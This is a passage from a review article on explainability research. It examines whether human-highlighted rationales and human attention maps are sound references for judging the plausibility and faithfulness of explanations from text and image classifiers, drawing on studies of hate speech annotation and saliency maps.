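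Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, each highlighting the three sentences one network had chosen, and picked the copy whose highlights better supported the classification. Across 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, the workers preferred the network trained on rationales for 43% and the network trained only on labels for 20%, and rated them equal for 36%. In two examples from the paper, the label-only network chose more sentences about the plot, while the network trained on rationales chose sentences of opinion. The network trained on rationales was also slightly more accurate, at 90.0% against 88.5%, but this is a difference of only three of the 200 test reviews.

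Strout and colleagues had workers judge plausibility and did not measure faithfulness. They justified asking people by arguing that explanations are meant to help users. This is reasonable if users only need to see evidence for a correct label. But a user who wants to know if the classifier relies on a shortcut needs to know that the highlighted sentences affected the prediction.

Imitating people more closely doesn't always make a classifier more accurate either. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton and colleagues found that the best training goal for reproducing human rationales is not necessarily the best one for predicting labels. In their MultiRC tests, missing evidence did more harm than extra words, so a model that marks too much could match people less well and still predict better. New training methods designed around such findings improved both label accuracy and the match with human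 rationales on three datasets, including a 3% gain in label accuracy on MultiRC.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training on rationales did not necessarily help a model classify texts from a different domain.

### Changed reasons or changed highlights?

If a model's highlights move closer to people's after training, the model may have started to use the evidence people mark, or it may only have learned what they tend to mark. Which is more likely depends on how the highlights are connected to the prediction. Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 classifier produced no highlights, so human rationales could affect only its decisions.

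In the network that Strout and colleagues trained on rationales, the sentence weights are part of the calculation, so learning new weights changes how much each sentence contributes. The highlighted sentences can still be a minor part of the decision. In a review of average length (32 sentences), if the three highlighted sentences have a weight of 0.9 each and the other 29 have 0.1 each, the highlighted sentences have a total weight of 2.7 and the rest 2.9.

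A model's highlights are less closely tied to its predictions when it learns to predict labels and highlights as two separate tasks that share some internal calculations. Kamp and colleagues discuss a 2022 finding that training a model's attention directly worked better than learning the two tasks together. One possible reason they give is that the part predicting the label doesn't make full use of what the model learned from the rationales. Such a model could highlight "absolutely superb" while basing its prediction on a stray "#1".

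The networks' mistakes are some evidence of which of these has happened. When both of Strout and colleagues' networks misclassified a review, the one trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. This suggests that the rationale-trained network's highlights were more closely tied to its decisions. But the published accuracies imply that there were only about nine such reviews, and Strout and colleagues considered the analysis too small to be conclusive.

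A better test would train one model with rationales and one without, mask the same human-marked words in the inputs to both, and compare how much their predictions change. Masking each model's own highlights wouldn't work as well, because rationale training targets those directly. If confidence drops more in the model trained on rationales, after adjusting for each model's initial confidence, that model depends more on the human evidence.

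Planting a shortcut in the training data would give a clearer answer. Researchers could put "#1" in many positive training reviews, train both models, and test them on negative reviews that contain "#1". If the model trained on rationales highlights phrases such as "absolutely dreadful" but predicts "positive" as often as the other model, the training has changed its highlights but not its reliance on the shortcut. If it makes fewer such errors, the training has reduced that reliance. A third model trained on randomly placed highlights would show whether the improvement depends on what people marked or would come from any extra training signal.

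### When faithfulness tests disagree

All of these comparisons depend on the choice of faithfulness test. The legal study shows how much, because Namazov and colleagues applied several tests to the same classifier. The table gives the normalised scores alongside LEGAL-BERT's F1 when given only the highlights and when given only the rest of the text.

| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1, highlights only | F1, highlights removed (lower is better) |
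|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC does best on both normalised scores, attention does best when the classifier is given only the highlighted text, and LIME does best when it is given only the rest. LEGAL-BERT's F1 was nearly as high on attention's highlights as on the full text (0.73 against 0.77), although those highlights had about the same normalised sufficiency as random ones. The normalised scores measure the model's confidence in its original prediction, whereas F1 measures how well its predictions match the court's decisions.

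Highlight length also differs between methods, which can affect all four columns. To control for this, the team used a test called remove and retrain. They removed the same share of top-ranked words for every method from the training and test texts, trained a new classifier on what was left, and measured how far its performance fell. Attention did best, and ISR did better than MaRC, although MaRC had done better than ISR on the normalised scores. The test has a weakness, because the new classifier isn't the one that the methods explained. If a case contains two equally good pieces of evidence and the original classifier used only one, a faithful method will mark that one, but the new classifier can still learn to use the other.

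Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't settled whether masking tests measure faithfulness. They cite a 2022 study in which different ways of altering a model's input produced very different sets of "faithful" words. Ju and colleagues' rankings also changed depending on how the test altered words.

Planted tokens avoid most of this dispute, because researchers know which tokens the model needs. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues' results partly support the 2020 ranking. The L2 gradient method, which had done well on both measures for e-SNLI, found nearly all the planted tokens. Gradient times input without the L2 step had done poorly on both, and it missed many of the planted tokens.

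## Whose rationales should count when the task is subjective?

In a subjective task, such as judging whether a post is offensive, the words people highlight may depend on who they are. An explanation's score then depends partly on whom the researchers hired and how they combined the highlights.

### Six groups of annotators

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard collected new rationales for SST-2, CoS-E and DynaSent, a set of sentences from customer reviews. They recruited Black, Latino and White annotators through Prolific and split each ethnic group by age, into those under 36 and those over 37. After exclusions, 744 people had annotated about ten texts each, and every text had one annotator from each of the six groups. Annotators chose a label and then marked the words that supported it.

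The team compared rationales only for the 522 texts that all six annotators labelled the same way. People who agreed on a label could still have different reasons for it. One CoS-E question asks where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is a bus depot. The team points out that one person might base this answer on "people standing" and another on "a line outside".

On the two sentiment datasets, younger Black annotators' rationales matched the other groups' rationales least. The length of their rationales doesn't seem to fully explain this. They marked the smallest share of words on SST-2 (25.1%), which would tend to lower their F1 with anyone, but on DynaSent they marked slightly more than average (32.5% against 31.9%).

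We can't tell from the study how much of the difference comes from belonging to a group, because each text had only one annotator per group. Two younger Black annotators might agree no more with each other than with anyone else. The groups also overlap. Many people whom Prolific listed as Latino described themselves as White in the team's own survey, and the team replaced anyone whose answers didn't match.

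### Which groups the models matched

The team trained 16 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and extracted rationales with layer-wise relevance propagation and an attention-based method. On the sentiment datasets, the models' rationales generally matched those of older annotators better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity. The exception was SST-2, where they matched younger White annotators better than older ones. On CoS-E, there were no large differences between groups.

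Token F1 averaged 0.29 across the 16 models, with an average gap of 0.054 between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups. A model that predicted a group's labels well didn't necessarily match its rationales well, so comparing accuracy might not reveal such a gap. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their rationales mostly matched people's less well, and the gaps between groups were no smaller.

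Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that the age differences arise partly from the language of the reviews. Highlight length could be a simpler explanation. When they compared a model with a group, they kept the same share of words as the group marked on average. The F1 expected by chance is roughly that share, so it is higher for groups that mark more text. The table shows the percentage of words each group marked.

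| Annotators | DynaSent, younger | DynaSent, older | SST-2, younger | SST-2, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32.5 | 33.7 | 25.1 | 32.1 |
| Latino | 29.8 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| White | 29.1 | 34.7 | 32.7 | 29.1 |

Older annotators marked more text than younger ones in every comparison except among White annotators on SST-2, which is also the exception in the models' scores. On CoS-E, where the models matched all groups about equally well, the average share marked ranged only from 31.9% to 34.1% across groups. Differences in rationale length alone could produce a gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups of about 0.06 on DynaSent and 0.08 on SST-2, at least as large as the average gap the team found.

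The models' average F1 of 0.29 is also close to the score expected from randomly chosen words, so it is weak evidence that the models' rationales match any group's. These calculations are approximate because the published lengths seem to cover all the annotated texts, not just the 522 with agreed labels. A chance-corrected score for each group would show whether the models really match older annotators better.

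### Two collections of hate speech

In hate speech detection, annotators may disagree about both the label and the evidence. Mathew and colleagues point out that a word many people know as a racial slur is part of everyday online language among African Americans. The three annotators chose three different labels for 919 HateXplain posts, which the team left out of its analysis.

In the 11,415 posts that most annotators called hateful or offensive, people marked about 5.5 words on average to justify the majority's label. An annotator who thought one of these posts was harmless had no way to show why.

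*HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) added rationales to the 3,500 offensive comments in *HateBR* (2021), a Brazilian Portuguese collection labelled by specialists. The team's classifiers gave explanations that were plausible when compared with these rationales, but the best classifiers did not give faithful ones. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) introduces a later version of the corpus, in which experts marked words that carry moral meaning. The same comment could therefore have different gold rationales depending on whether annotators look for offence or moral content.

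*Disagreeing Rationales* reproduces a HateXplain post that insults people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hateful, and both marked "illegal", "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". One of them also marked "liberal". A third annotator called the post merely offensive, left "illegal" unmarked and added "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". The rationales of the two who agreed on the label have an F1 of 0.91 with each other, and 0.71 and 0.62 with the third annotator's.

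Six words in the post had marks from at least two people. One annotator chose exactly these words, so a majority vote makes that person's highlight the gold rationale and drops "idiot", the word that may have led the third annotator to choose the label "offensive". The paper also shows the rationales of two classifiers for this post. One marked the six majority words and the other marked all nine words anyone chose. Each has an F1 of 1 against the reference it matches and 0.80 against the other.

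### Combining several people's highlights

Suppose a text contains four relevant words, a, b, c and d. One person marks a and b, a second marks b and c, and a third marks b and d. A majority vote keeps only b, since only one person marked each of the other words. The union keeps every word that anyone marked, so it contains all four.

Researchers can also keep each annotator's highlights separate, score the model against each annotator, and report either the average or the highest score. Chiang and Lee, for example, used the highest of three kappas. The table shows the F1 scores for three possible model rationales.

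| Model marks | Majority | Union | Average over people | Closest person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| a, b | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A different explanation wins under each of three scoring rules. Scoring against the majority's rationale favors the explanation that finds what people have in common, scoring against the union of rationales favors the one that covers everything anyone thought relevant, and scoring against the closest person's rationale favors the one that reproduces one reader's complete answer. Averaging the scores over people instead makes all three explanations equal.

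A majority vote can also produce an empty gold rationale. If three readers each mark a different phrase that is enough on its own to justify the label, no phrase gets two votes, and all three are discarded. Taking the union keeps all three phrases, but it also keeps anything a reader marked carelessly.

Graded weights avoid the need to choose a cut-off. Each word's weight is the share of people who marked it, so b gets 1 and the other three words get a third each. These weights show how many people marked each word, but not which words the same person marked. If two people had marked only b and a third had marked all four words, the weights would be the same, but the people would be disagreeing about how much to mark rather than about which second word matters.

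Mathew and colleagues used such weights as targets for a model's attention. They rescaled the weights to add up to 1 for each post, using a setting that controls how far the attention concentrates on the marked words. They chose this setting on validation data, so how much a disputed word counts depends on this choice as well as on the annotators.

Training on these targets raised the token F1 of attention-based rationales, which measures their overlap with the words people marked, from 0.369 to 0.506 for a small recurrent network but lowered it from 0.497 to 0.411 for BERT. BERT still got better at telling toxic posts about a community from normal ones about it, improving from 0.762 to 0.807 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human rationales apparently helped BERT treat communities more fairly.

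### Does the closest match also lead on comprehensiveness?

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato and colleagues compared ways of combining highlights when training classifiers, using BERT for HateXplain and a Portuguese version of BERT for HateBRXplain. One training method, masked rationale prediction (MRP), first trains the model to predict which words people highlighted, then trains it to classify. The other, supervised rational attention (SRA), trains the classifier while pushing part of its attention towards the human rationale.

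The table gives results for eight settings that the team ran on both datasets. "Graded" settings also used graded labels, which record how many annotators chose each class. The words in brackets name the formula that penalizes the model for departing from the human weights.

| Training rationale | HateXplain: token F1 | HateXplain: comprehensiveness | HateBRXplain: token F1 | HateBRXplain: comprehensiveness |
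|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.552 | 0.158 |
| MRP, union | 0.534 | 0.421 | 0.479 | 0.218 |
| MRP, graded (squared error) | 0.373 | 0.260 | 0.466 | 0.190 |
| SRA, majority | 0.651 | 0.417 | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| SRA, union | 0.612 | 0.428 | 0.556 | 0.259 |
| SRA, random words | 0.635 | 0.380 | 0.535 | 0.268 |
| SRA, graded (cross-entropy) | 0.474 | 0.332 | 0.322 | 0.142 |
| SRA, graded (KL divergence) | 0.681 | 0.406 | 0.655 | 0.388 |

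On HateXplain, SRA with graded weights and KL divergence matched people best, with the highest token F1, and also had the best sufficiency score. But MRP with majority highlights had the highest comprehensiveness despite a much lower F1, so the answer also depends on which test of faithfulness researchers use.

On HateBRXplain, SRA with majority highlights scored best on every overlap measure and on both of these faithfulness tests. The team also ran a version of the comprehensiveness test that fades each word in proportion to its attention instead of removing words. MRP trained on the union scored highest on that test (0.606), although its token F1 was among the lowest.

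Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded and other less strict references generally capture human variation better than majority votes. Their results on agreement with people support this only in part, since majority highlights were best on HateBRXplain. On HateXplain, changing the penalty formula raised graded SRA's F1 from 0.474 to 0.681, more than the gap between majority highlights and the better graded version. Each setting used one random seed, so another run could change the order of close results.

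Puzzlingly, the setting with random words had the highest IOU-F1 on HateXplain (0.557) and a token F1 close to that of majority highlights. The paper describes these training rationales as "tokens randomly sampled", which leaves open whether they came from the whole post or only from the words people had marked. If they came from the whole post, the classifier can't have learned its highlights from people's choices, and a good overlap score would be poor evidence that the training had taught it human reasons.

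### Sampling among the rules

In *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, Tsukamoto and Li (2026) prepared three versions of each HateXplain rationale to avoid committing to one rule. The versions contain the words marked by all annotators, by most, or by at least one. For each post, their method randomly picks one version in each pass through the training data, so BERT is trained with a disputed word marked as evidence in some passes but not in others.

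| Training rationale | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by all | 0.685 | 0.531 | 0.554 | 0.051 |
| Marked by most | 0.684 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.072 |
| Marked by any | 0.676 | 0.579 | 0.573 | 0.054 |
| Sampled | 0.690 | 0.569 | 0.526 | 0.040 |
| Graded average | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.494 | 0.096 |

Sampling gave the best sufficiency and the highest accuracy apart from the graded average. It correctly classified about ten more of the 1,924 test posts than the method that used only the words all annotators marked, and Tsukamoto and Li ran each method only once. They acknowledge that the differences are modest and that other random seeds could change them.

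Here the union had the highest token F1 and comprehensiveness, so the explanations that best matched the human rationales were also the most comprehensive. Graded weights produced the worst token F1, whereas one of Muscato and colleagues' graded versions produced their best on the same dataset. The two studies don't support a general recommendation for graded weights or any other rule. Sampling also draws only from the three combined versions, so the model trains on one annotator's complete highlight only if it happens to match one of them.

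### One label, several reasons

*Disagreeing Rationales* cites two studies of natural language inference, the task in e-SNLI, as showing that annotators can also agree on a label but justify it differently, or choose different labels for similar reasons (Jiang et al., 2023; Hong et al., 2025). No method of combining the labels would show whether annotators reasoned alike.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) studied the causes of such disagreements. Three annotators read Reddit comments in their original conversations and answered questions about what each comment implied, such as whom it concerned and whether it described that person's behaviour or a situation. The annotators then reviewed their own answers alongside the others' for 47 English comments that all three thought had a toxic implication.

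All three annotators originally gave the same answer for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and accepted different answers that could be correct at the same time, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings that the annotators considered valid.

One comment discussed religion in Turkey and asked whether an earthquake was God's punishment. Different annotators thought it was about harm to Muslim Turks, President Erdogan's behaviour or his government's behaviour, and they decided that all three answers were right. If they had highlighted their evidence, they would probably have marked different words, and a majority vote might have rejected highlights that everyone would have accepted.

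The review also found real mistakes, which affected 2% to 21% of comments depending on the question. Agreement on a complete set of answers was much rarer, and apparently rose only from 4% to 43% after mistakes were corrected and annotators accepted each other's answers. The sample also favoured agreement, because it left out comments whose annotators had disagreed about whether there was a toxic implication at all. Annotators answered questions rather than highlighting text, so we can't assume the same share of disagreements about highlights would disappear.

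People may disagree about whether a highlight is acceptable, so asking them won't always settle the question. Muscato and colleagues asked five people of different ages, genders and nationalities to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible a classifier's rationales were for 40 posts. For a post mocking girls who join the Boy Scouts, the ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. For another post, four people gave a 4 and one gave a 3.

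### Keeping every perspective or setting a norm

Muscato and colleagues argue that variation in labels and rationales reflects people's different perspectives and shouldn't be treated as noise. They warn that imposing a majority view may silence the people best placed to recognize subtle harm, since hateful content and moderation errors disproportionately affect marginalized communities. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that rationales can reveal why annotators disagree, for example because the instructions are ambiguous.

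This is a good reason to publish individual highlights, but it doesn't show that averaging them protects minorities. If one annotator in six recognizes a coded insult, the word gets a weight of one sixth, and an explanation that misses it loses little of its score. A separate score for each group or annotator would show the problem, but each group would need several annotators per text, or one person's habits could look like the group's view.

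One reason to judge rationales against a norm is that many classifiers enforce rules. Calabrese and colleagues (2022), cited by Schouten and colleagues, argue that many moderation decisions depend on the exact rules, since human moderators follow written guidelines. If so, an annotator who ignores the guidelines has made a mistake, even if their reaction is sincere.

*X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in three languages, shows this approach in practice. Its annotators began with detailed guidelines but didn't agree well enough. After more guidance sessions, they annotated the data again and agreement rose. This suggests that they learned to apply the same guidance, but it doesn't show that the guidance is right or that readers who hadn't attended the sessions would choose the same words.

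Evidence also suggests that some disagreement is error. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the SRA paper, two researchers reviewed the 597 HateXplain test posts on which their classifier disagreed with the majority label. They judged 335 problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. Some of these posts would lack highlights only because the majority had mislabelled them. However, the researchers checked only posts that counted against their own classifier. To estimate how common such errors are, they would also have needed to review posts where it agreed with the label, without knowing its predictions.

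The right position depends on what the label means. If it records whether a post offends people, the classifier is supposed to predict their reactions. Two readers who are offended by different words can then both be right, so researchers should keep each reader's highlights separate. If the label records whether a post breaks a rule, highlights unrelated to the rule are errors. For example, if a platform bans attacks on people for their religion but allows ordinary insults, "idiot" alone would be poor evidence that the post about immigration breaks the rule, even if that word offended the reader most. HateXplain falls between these cases because its annotators received a definition of each category, but the gold label came from their votes.

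Even under a shared rule, more than one rationale can be correct. The two human rights specialists, for example, applied the same convention but highlighted different facts. A post may also break a rule in two places, either of which would be enough. Researchers who set a rule could ask people trained in it to approve or reject each annotator's highlight, then score an explanation against the closest approved one. Explanations would lose points for using evidence the rule excludes, but not for choosing one valid piece of evidence over another.

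## Are human attention maps a sound reference for explanations of image models?

Researchers often explain an image model's prediction with a saliency map, in which an attribution method scores each region of the picture by importance. They compare these maps with human attention maps, which show the regions people looked at, uncovered or clicked during a task, or with outlines drawn by experts. These references share most of the weaknesses of highlighted text and have one of their own. A bright spot in the middle of every picture can match the human reference better than a real model's map does, even though the spot contains no information about the picture or the model.

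### Uncovering, clicking, looking and outlining

Suppose people have to say what is in a photograph of a lighthouse on a coast with a boat nearby. Researchers have several ways to find out which regions of the photograph matter to these people.

One way to collect a human attention map is to show people a blurred copy of the image and let them sharpen parts of it with the mouse. The resulting map records what they needed to see in detail. If they can already tell the answer from a blurred shape, such as that of a tower, they have no reason to sharpen it, so the map can miss the most important evidence. It can also include places where they looked but found nothing useful.

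Another method is to show people the whole photograph and ask them to click on or paint the most informative parts. This records an opinion, much like highlighting a text. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (*Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, 2023) point out that people may not know which parts they use. They might paint the tower because it defines a lighthouse and leave out the sea, although the sea helped them recognise the scene.

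Eye tracking doesn't depend on introspection. But people can recognize what kind of scene they are viewing without moving their eyes, so some of the evidence they use doesn't appear in the eye-tracking record. Faces and other eye-catching things attract the gaze even when they are irrelevant. People also look where they expect to find something that turns out not to be there.

Experts' outlines are common in medicine, where a radiologist might draw a line around a tumour on a scan. The outline shows where the tumour is but not which part of it the radiologist needed to see, and everything inside the line counts equally.

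A low score also means different things in human and model maps. In a human map, a low score for a boat can mean that the person never looked at it and so didn't see it sharply. An image network processes the entire photograph, so a low score in its map means only that the boat contributed little to the prediction.

### Scores for maps

Suppose the lighthouse photograph is divided into 100 equal squares, 20 of which contain the tower. One person outlines the whole tower. The ten highest-scoring squares in the model's saliency map all lie in the tower's lower half. The intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the two regions divided by their combined area, is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5.

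The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring point in the saliency map falls inside the human outline. Here it does, so the map scores a hit, regardless of how much of the rest of the tower it covers and even though it also marks the boat. If a second person outlines only the lantern at the top, which takes up four squares, the same map has an IoU of 0 and misses in the pointing game. A random point would hit the first outline 20% of the time and the second 4% of the time, so hit rates mean little unless we know how large the outlines are.

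Rank correlation needs no cut-off because it compares how the two maps rank all 100 squares, from most to least important. Unlike IoU, it rewards agreement about unimportant areas. A saliency map can raise its score considerably by ranking the empty sky last, as people do.

All three scores reward maps that favour the centre, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and people tend to look there even when the relevant things are elsewhere. A map with one bright spot at the centre is therefore a useful baseline, and it is usually harder to beat than random scores.

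### Questions about pictures

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) collected human attention maps for a task in which a model answers a question about a picture. Crowd workers saw a blurred picture and a question, and rubbed the regions they needed to sharpen to answer it. Repeated rubbing made a region sharper, so the maps are graded. Workers uncovered the player and racket when asked what game some people were playing, and the floor when asked about the surface in the same picture.

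The team tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves, and they sometimes stopped too early, for example after sharpening two of three players when asked how many there were. In the second, they were shown the correct answer and had to sharpen just enough for someone else to answer the question. In the third, they saw both the answer and the original picture.

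A new group then answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. They were right 75.2% of the time with maps from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% for the original pictures. Workers in the third version had the most information but produced the least useful maps. Das and colleagues found that this version was counterintuitive, because workers had to imagine someone answering without the picture in front of them. Annotators who highlight a text are in a similar position, since they have read all of it and often know the label.

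The scores for the second version suggest that its maps contain nearly everything people need. However, the rest of the picture was blurred rather than hidden, and the comparison has no score for a fully blurred picture, so we can't tell how much the sharpened regions contributed.

Das and colleagues used the second version to collect maps for almost 60,000 pairs of pictures and questions. They compared the maps with the attention weights of two question-answering models, Stacked Attention Network (SAN) and Hierarchical Co-Attention (HieCoAtt), which produces three sets of weights. They also tested a program that predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. It receives no question and is unrelated to either model. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human maps. The last column includes only human maps that did not correlate positively with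 a central spot.

| Map | All human maps | Human maps away from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, best of three | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Free-viewing program | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Central spot | 0.458 | Not given |
| Another person | 0.623 | Not given |

The free-viewing program and the central spot both matched the human maps almost twice as well as either model did. A researcher who used the human maps to choose the best explanation of HieCoAtt would therefore have chosen a map unrelated to that model.

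The program's lead disappears in the last column because its own maps had a correlation of 0.877 with the central spot. The best HieCoAtt weights then come out ahead, which Das and colleagues find promising, but their correlation of 0.114 is weak. The control also isn't neutral, because removing every human map that leaned towards the centre leaves the cases in which favouring the centre is a mistake. It would be fairer to keep all the maps and measure how well a model predicts the part of each human map that the central spot doesn't explain.

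HieCoAtt also answered more questions correctly than SAN (62.1% against 58.9%). Das and colleagues suggested that models' attention might become more like people's as the models improve, though they had only two models to compare.

### Do more accurate networks use the regions people choose?

Testing this properly takes many networks and many human maps. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected the maps with an online game called ClickMe. A player sees a photograph and the name of its category, and paints the parts most informative for recognising it. An image network receives only the painted parts and predicts the category. The player earns more points the sooner the prediction is correct. The round ends after seven seconds without a correct prediction, which happened in 47% of rounds. The game's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499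 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image classifiers.

Players could have learned to paint whatever the network responded to rather than what helps people. To check for this, the team included photographs from an earlier game, Clicktionary, in which one person reveals parts of a picture and another guesses. Maps from the two games were strongly correlated, so replacing the human partner with a network probably didn't distort the maps much.

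Linsley and colleagues also tested whether the painted regions are enough for people to recognise what a photograph shows. They flashed photographs at 120 crowd workers, who had about half a second to decide whether each one showed an animal. Some workers saw the regions that ClickMe players would favour, and others saw regions that attract people's attention when they have no task. The first group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while the second needed the full photograph to reach its own best. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) had likewise found at best a weak association between *Clicktionary* maps and maps of where people look. Researchers call both kinds of map human attention, but regions that catch the eye are a different reference from regions that identify an object.

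In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the ClickMe maps with saliency maps from 84 image networks, computed with a gradient method. They divided the rank correlation between model and human maps by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. A score of 100% would mean that a network matches people as well as the two halves match each other.

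The best match was only 38%, for DenseNet121. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match tended to get worse as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, matched people at 22%, no better than a network that was 63% accurate. People concentrated on parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings.

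The centre was a strong baseline here too. Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into one, which had a bright centre, and compared it with the map for each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the photographs' maps more closely than this average, which is the same for every photograph.

These results could mean that accurate networks increasingly rely on evidence people ignore, or that gradients describe the newer networks less well. Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted tokens showed that the same gradient method can work well for one type of text model and badly for another. Either explanation would produce a low match with human maps, so the match alone can't show which is correct.

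Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on gradients. In it, 199 people classified pictures as animals or non-animals while the team varied how much of the important area was visible. The team compared how people and networks used these regions, and again found that more accurate networks resembled people less. This makes it less likely that the earlier result is entirely due to the use of gradients. However, objects cut out against visual noise are unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so the test is open to the same objection that Hase and colleagues raise to texts with most of their words removed.

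*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same trade-off and the same three datasets, so it isn't independent confirmation. The 84 networks date from 2022 or earlier and sort pictures into categories. Models that answer written questions about pictures learn from different data and do a different task, and we can't infer from the trend among these older networks whether newer ones match people better.

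Accurate networks don't have to differ from people, though. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to classify photographs while keeping their gradient maps close to the ClickMe maps. The retrained networks were more accurate than the ordinary versions, and their maps were closer to people's. As with text models trained on human rationales, the closer match alone doesn't show that the networks classified photographs for the same reasons people do.

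### Changing the task and the type of picture

Müller and colleagues tested how much the collection method matters. They had 25 people sort 60 pictures into six categories three times. The first time, the team only recorded where people looked. The second time, it asked them to look deliberately at the areas most relevant to their decision. The third time, people outlined the relevant area after answering.

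The pictures showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) or landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). The team compared the combined human maps with maps from Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method for image networks. Grad-CAM takes the patterns that a network's last image-processing layer detects, uses gradients to weight each pattern by its importance for a category, and adds up the weighted maps of where the patterns occur. The resulting maps were coarse grids of 14 by 14 squares, which the team enlarged to fit the pictures.

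The team kept the top 5% of each map and calculated the Dice score, which has the same formula as token F1. Two random areas of this size would score 0.05 on average. The team also calculated the ordinary correlation between the complete maps.

| Human map compared with Grad-CAM | Objects: Dice | Indoor: Dice | Landscapes: Dice | Objects: correlation | Indoor: correlation | Landscapes: correlation |
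|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Drawn outline | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The same saliency maps for objects score 0.40 against where people looked and 0.53 against what they drew. When people looked at lighthouses, they also looked at boats, which they left out of their drawings. Grad-CAM usually did not highlight boats by the sea, so it matched the drawings better. It tended to highlight the lower part of a tower, while people preferred the top.

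For landscapes, drawings have the lowest Dice score of the collection methods, barely above chance, but the highest correlation. The people drawing had no obvious area to choose. Some outlined nearly all the sand in a desert and others a small patch, and together their outlines covered an average of 60.5% of each landscape. The 5% that most people happened to include is therefore fairly arbitrary. The complete maps may still correlate because both the drawings and Grad-CAM highlight broad, smooth areas.

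Whether human maps resemble each other more than they resemble the network's also depends on the score used. By Dice score, drawings were closer to the same people's spontaneous gaze than to Grad-CAM for every type of picture, but by correlation they were closer to Grad-CAM. For objects, for example, drawings had a correlation of 0.55 with Grad-CAM and 0.28 with spontaneous gaze. Müller and colleagues conclude from the Dice scores that human maps are much more like each other than like the network's, but the correlations alone could support nearly the opposite conclusion about drawings.

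The order of the tasks may have affected these results, since everyone drew last, after seeing each picture twice. Müller and colleagues also warn against choosing the collection method that gives the highest match with a network. If researchers want to test whether people and networks use the same areas, they assume the answer by choosing the reference that makes the two look most alike.

### Radiologists' outlines

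Chest X-rays may be a better case for a human reference, because radiologists can outline a visible abnormality with some confidence. To find out what score to expect, researchers can ask a second group of radiologists to outline the same X-rays, then score their outlines against the first group's. Saliency maps have generally scored lower than the second group. The gap tends to be widest when the abnormality is small or has a complicated shape, as we would expect from methods that produce coarse maps.

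Comparing a saliency map with a doctor's outline of the disease is a good test of whether the map can show a doctor where the disease is. It is a poorer test of faithfulness, because a classifier can detect a disease without using the area inside the outline. Müller and colleagues cite a skin-disease classifier that relied on lips, hair or fingernails. A faithful map of this classifier would match a dermatologist's outline poorly, as with shortcuts in text.

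The amount of evidence a person outlines may also differ from the amount a classifier needs. A radiologist asked to outline an enlarged heart will probably trace all of it, while a network could recognise the enlargement from the heart's left and right edges. IoU would penalise a map that marks only those edges. The pointing game might not, but it would score a map that peaks in the middle of the heart just as highly.

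### Training on maps that nobody drew

If human maps show which parts of a picture matter, training a model on them should help it more than training on random maps. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often answer from the question alone. If most training questions about the colour of bananas have the answer "yellow", a model can learn to answer "yellow" without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this problem because the common answers in its test data differ from those in its training data.

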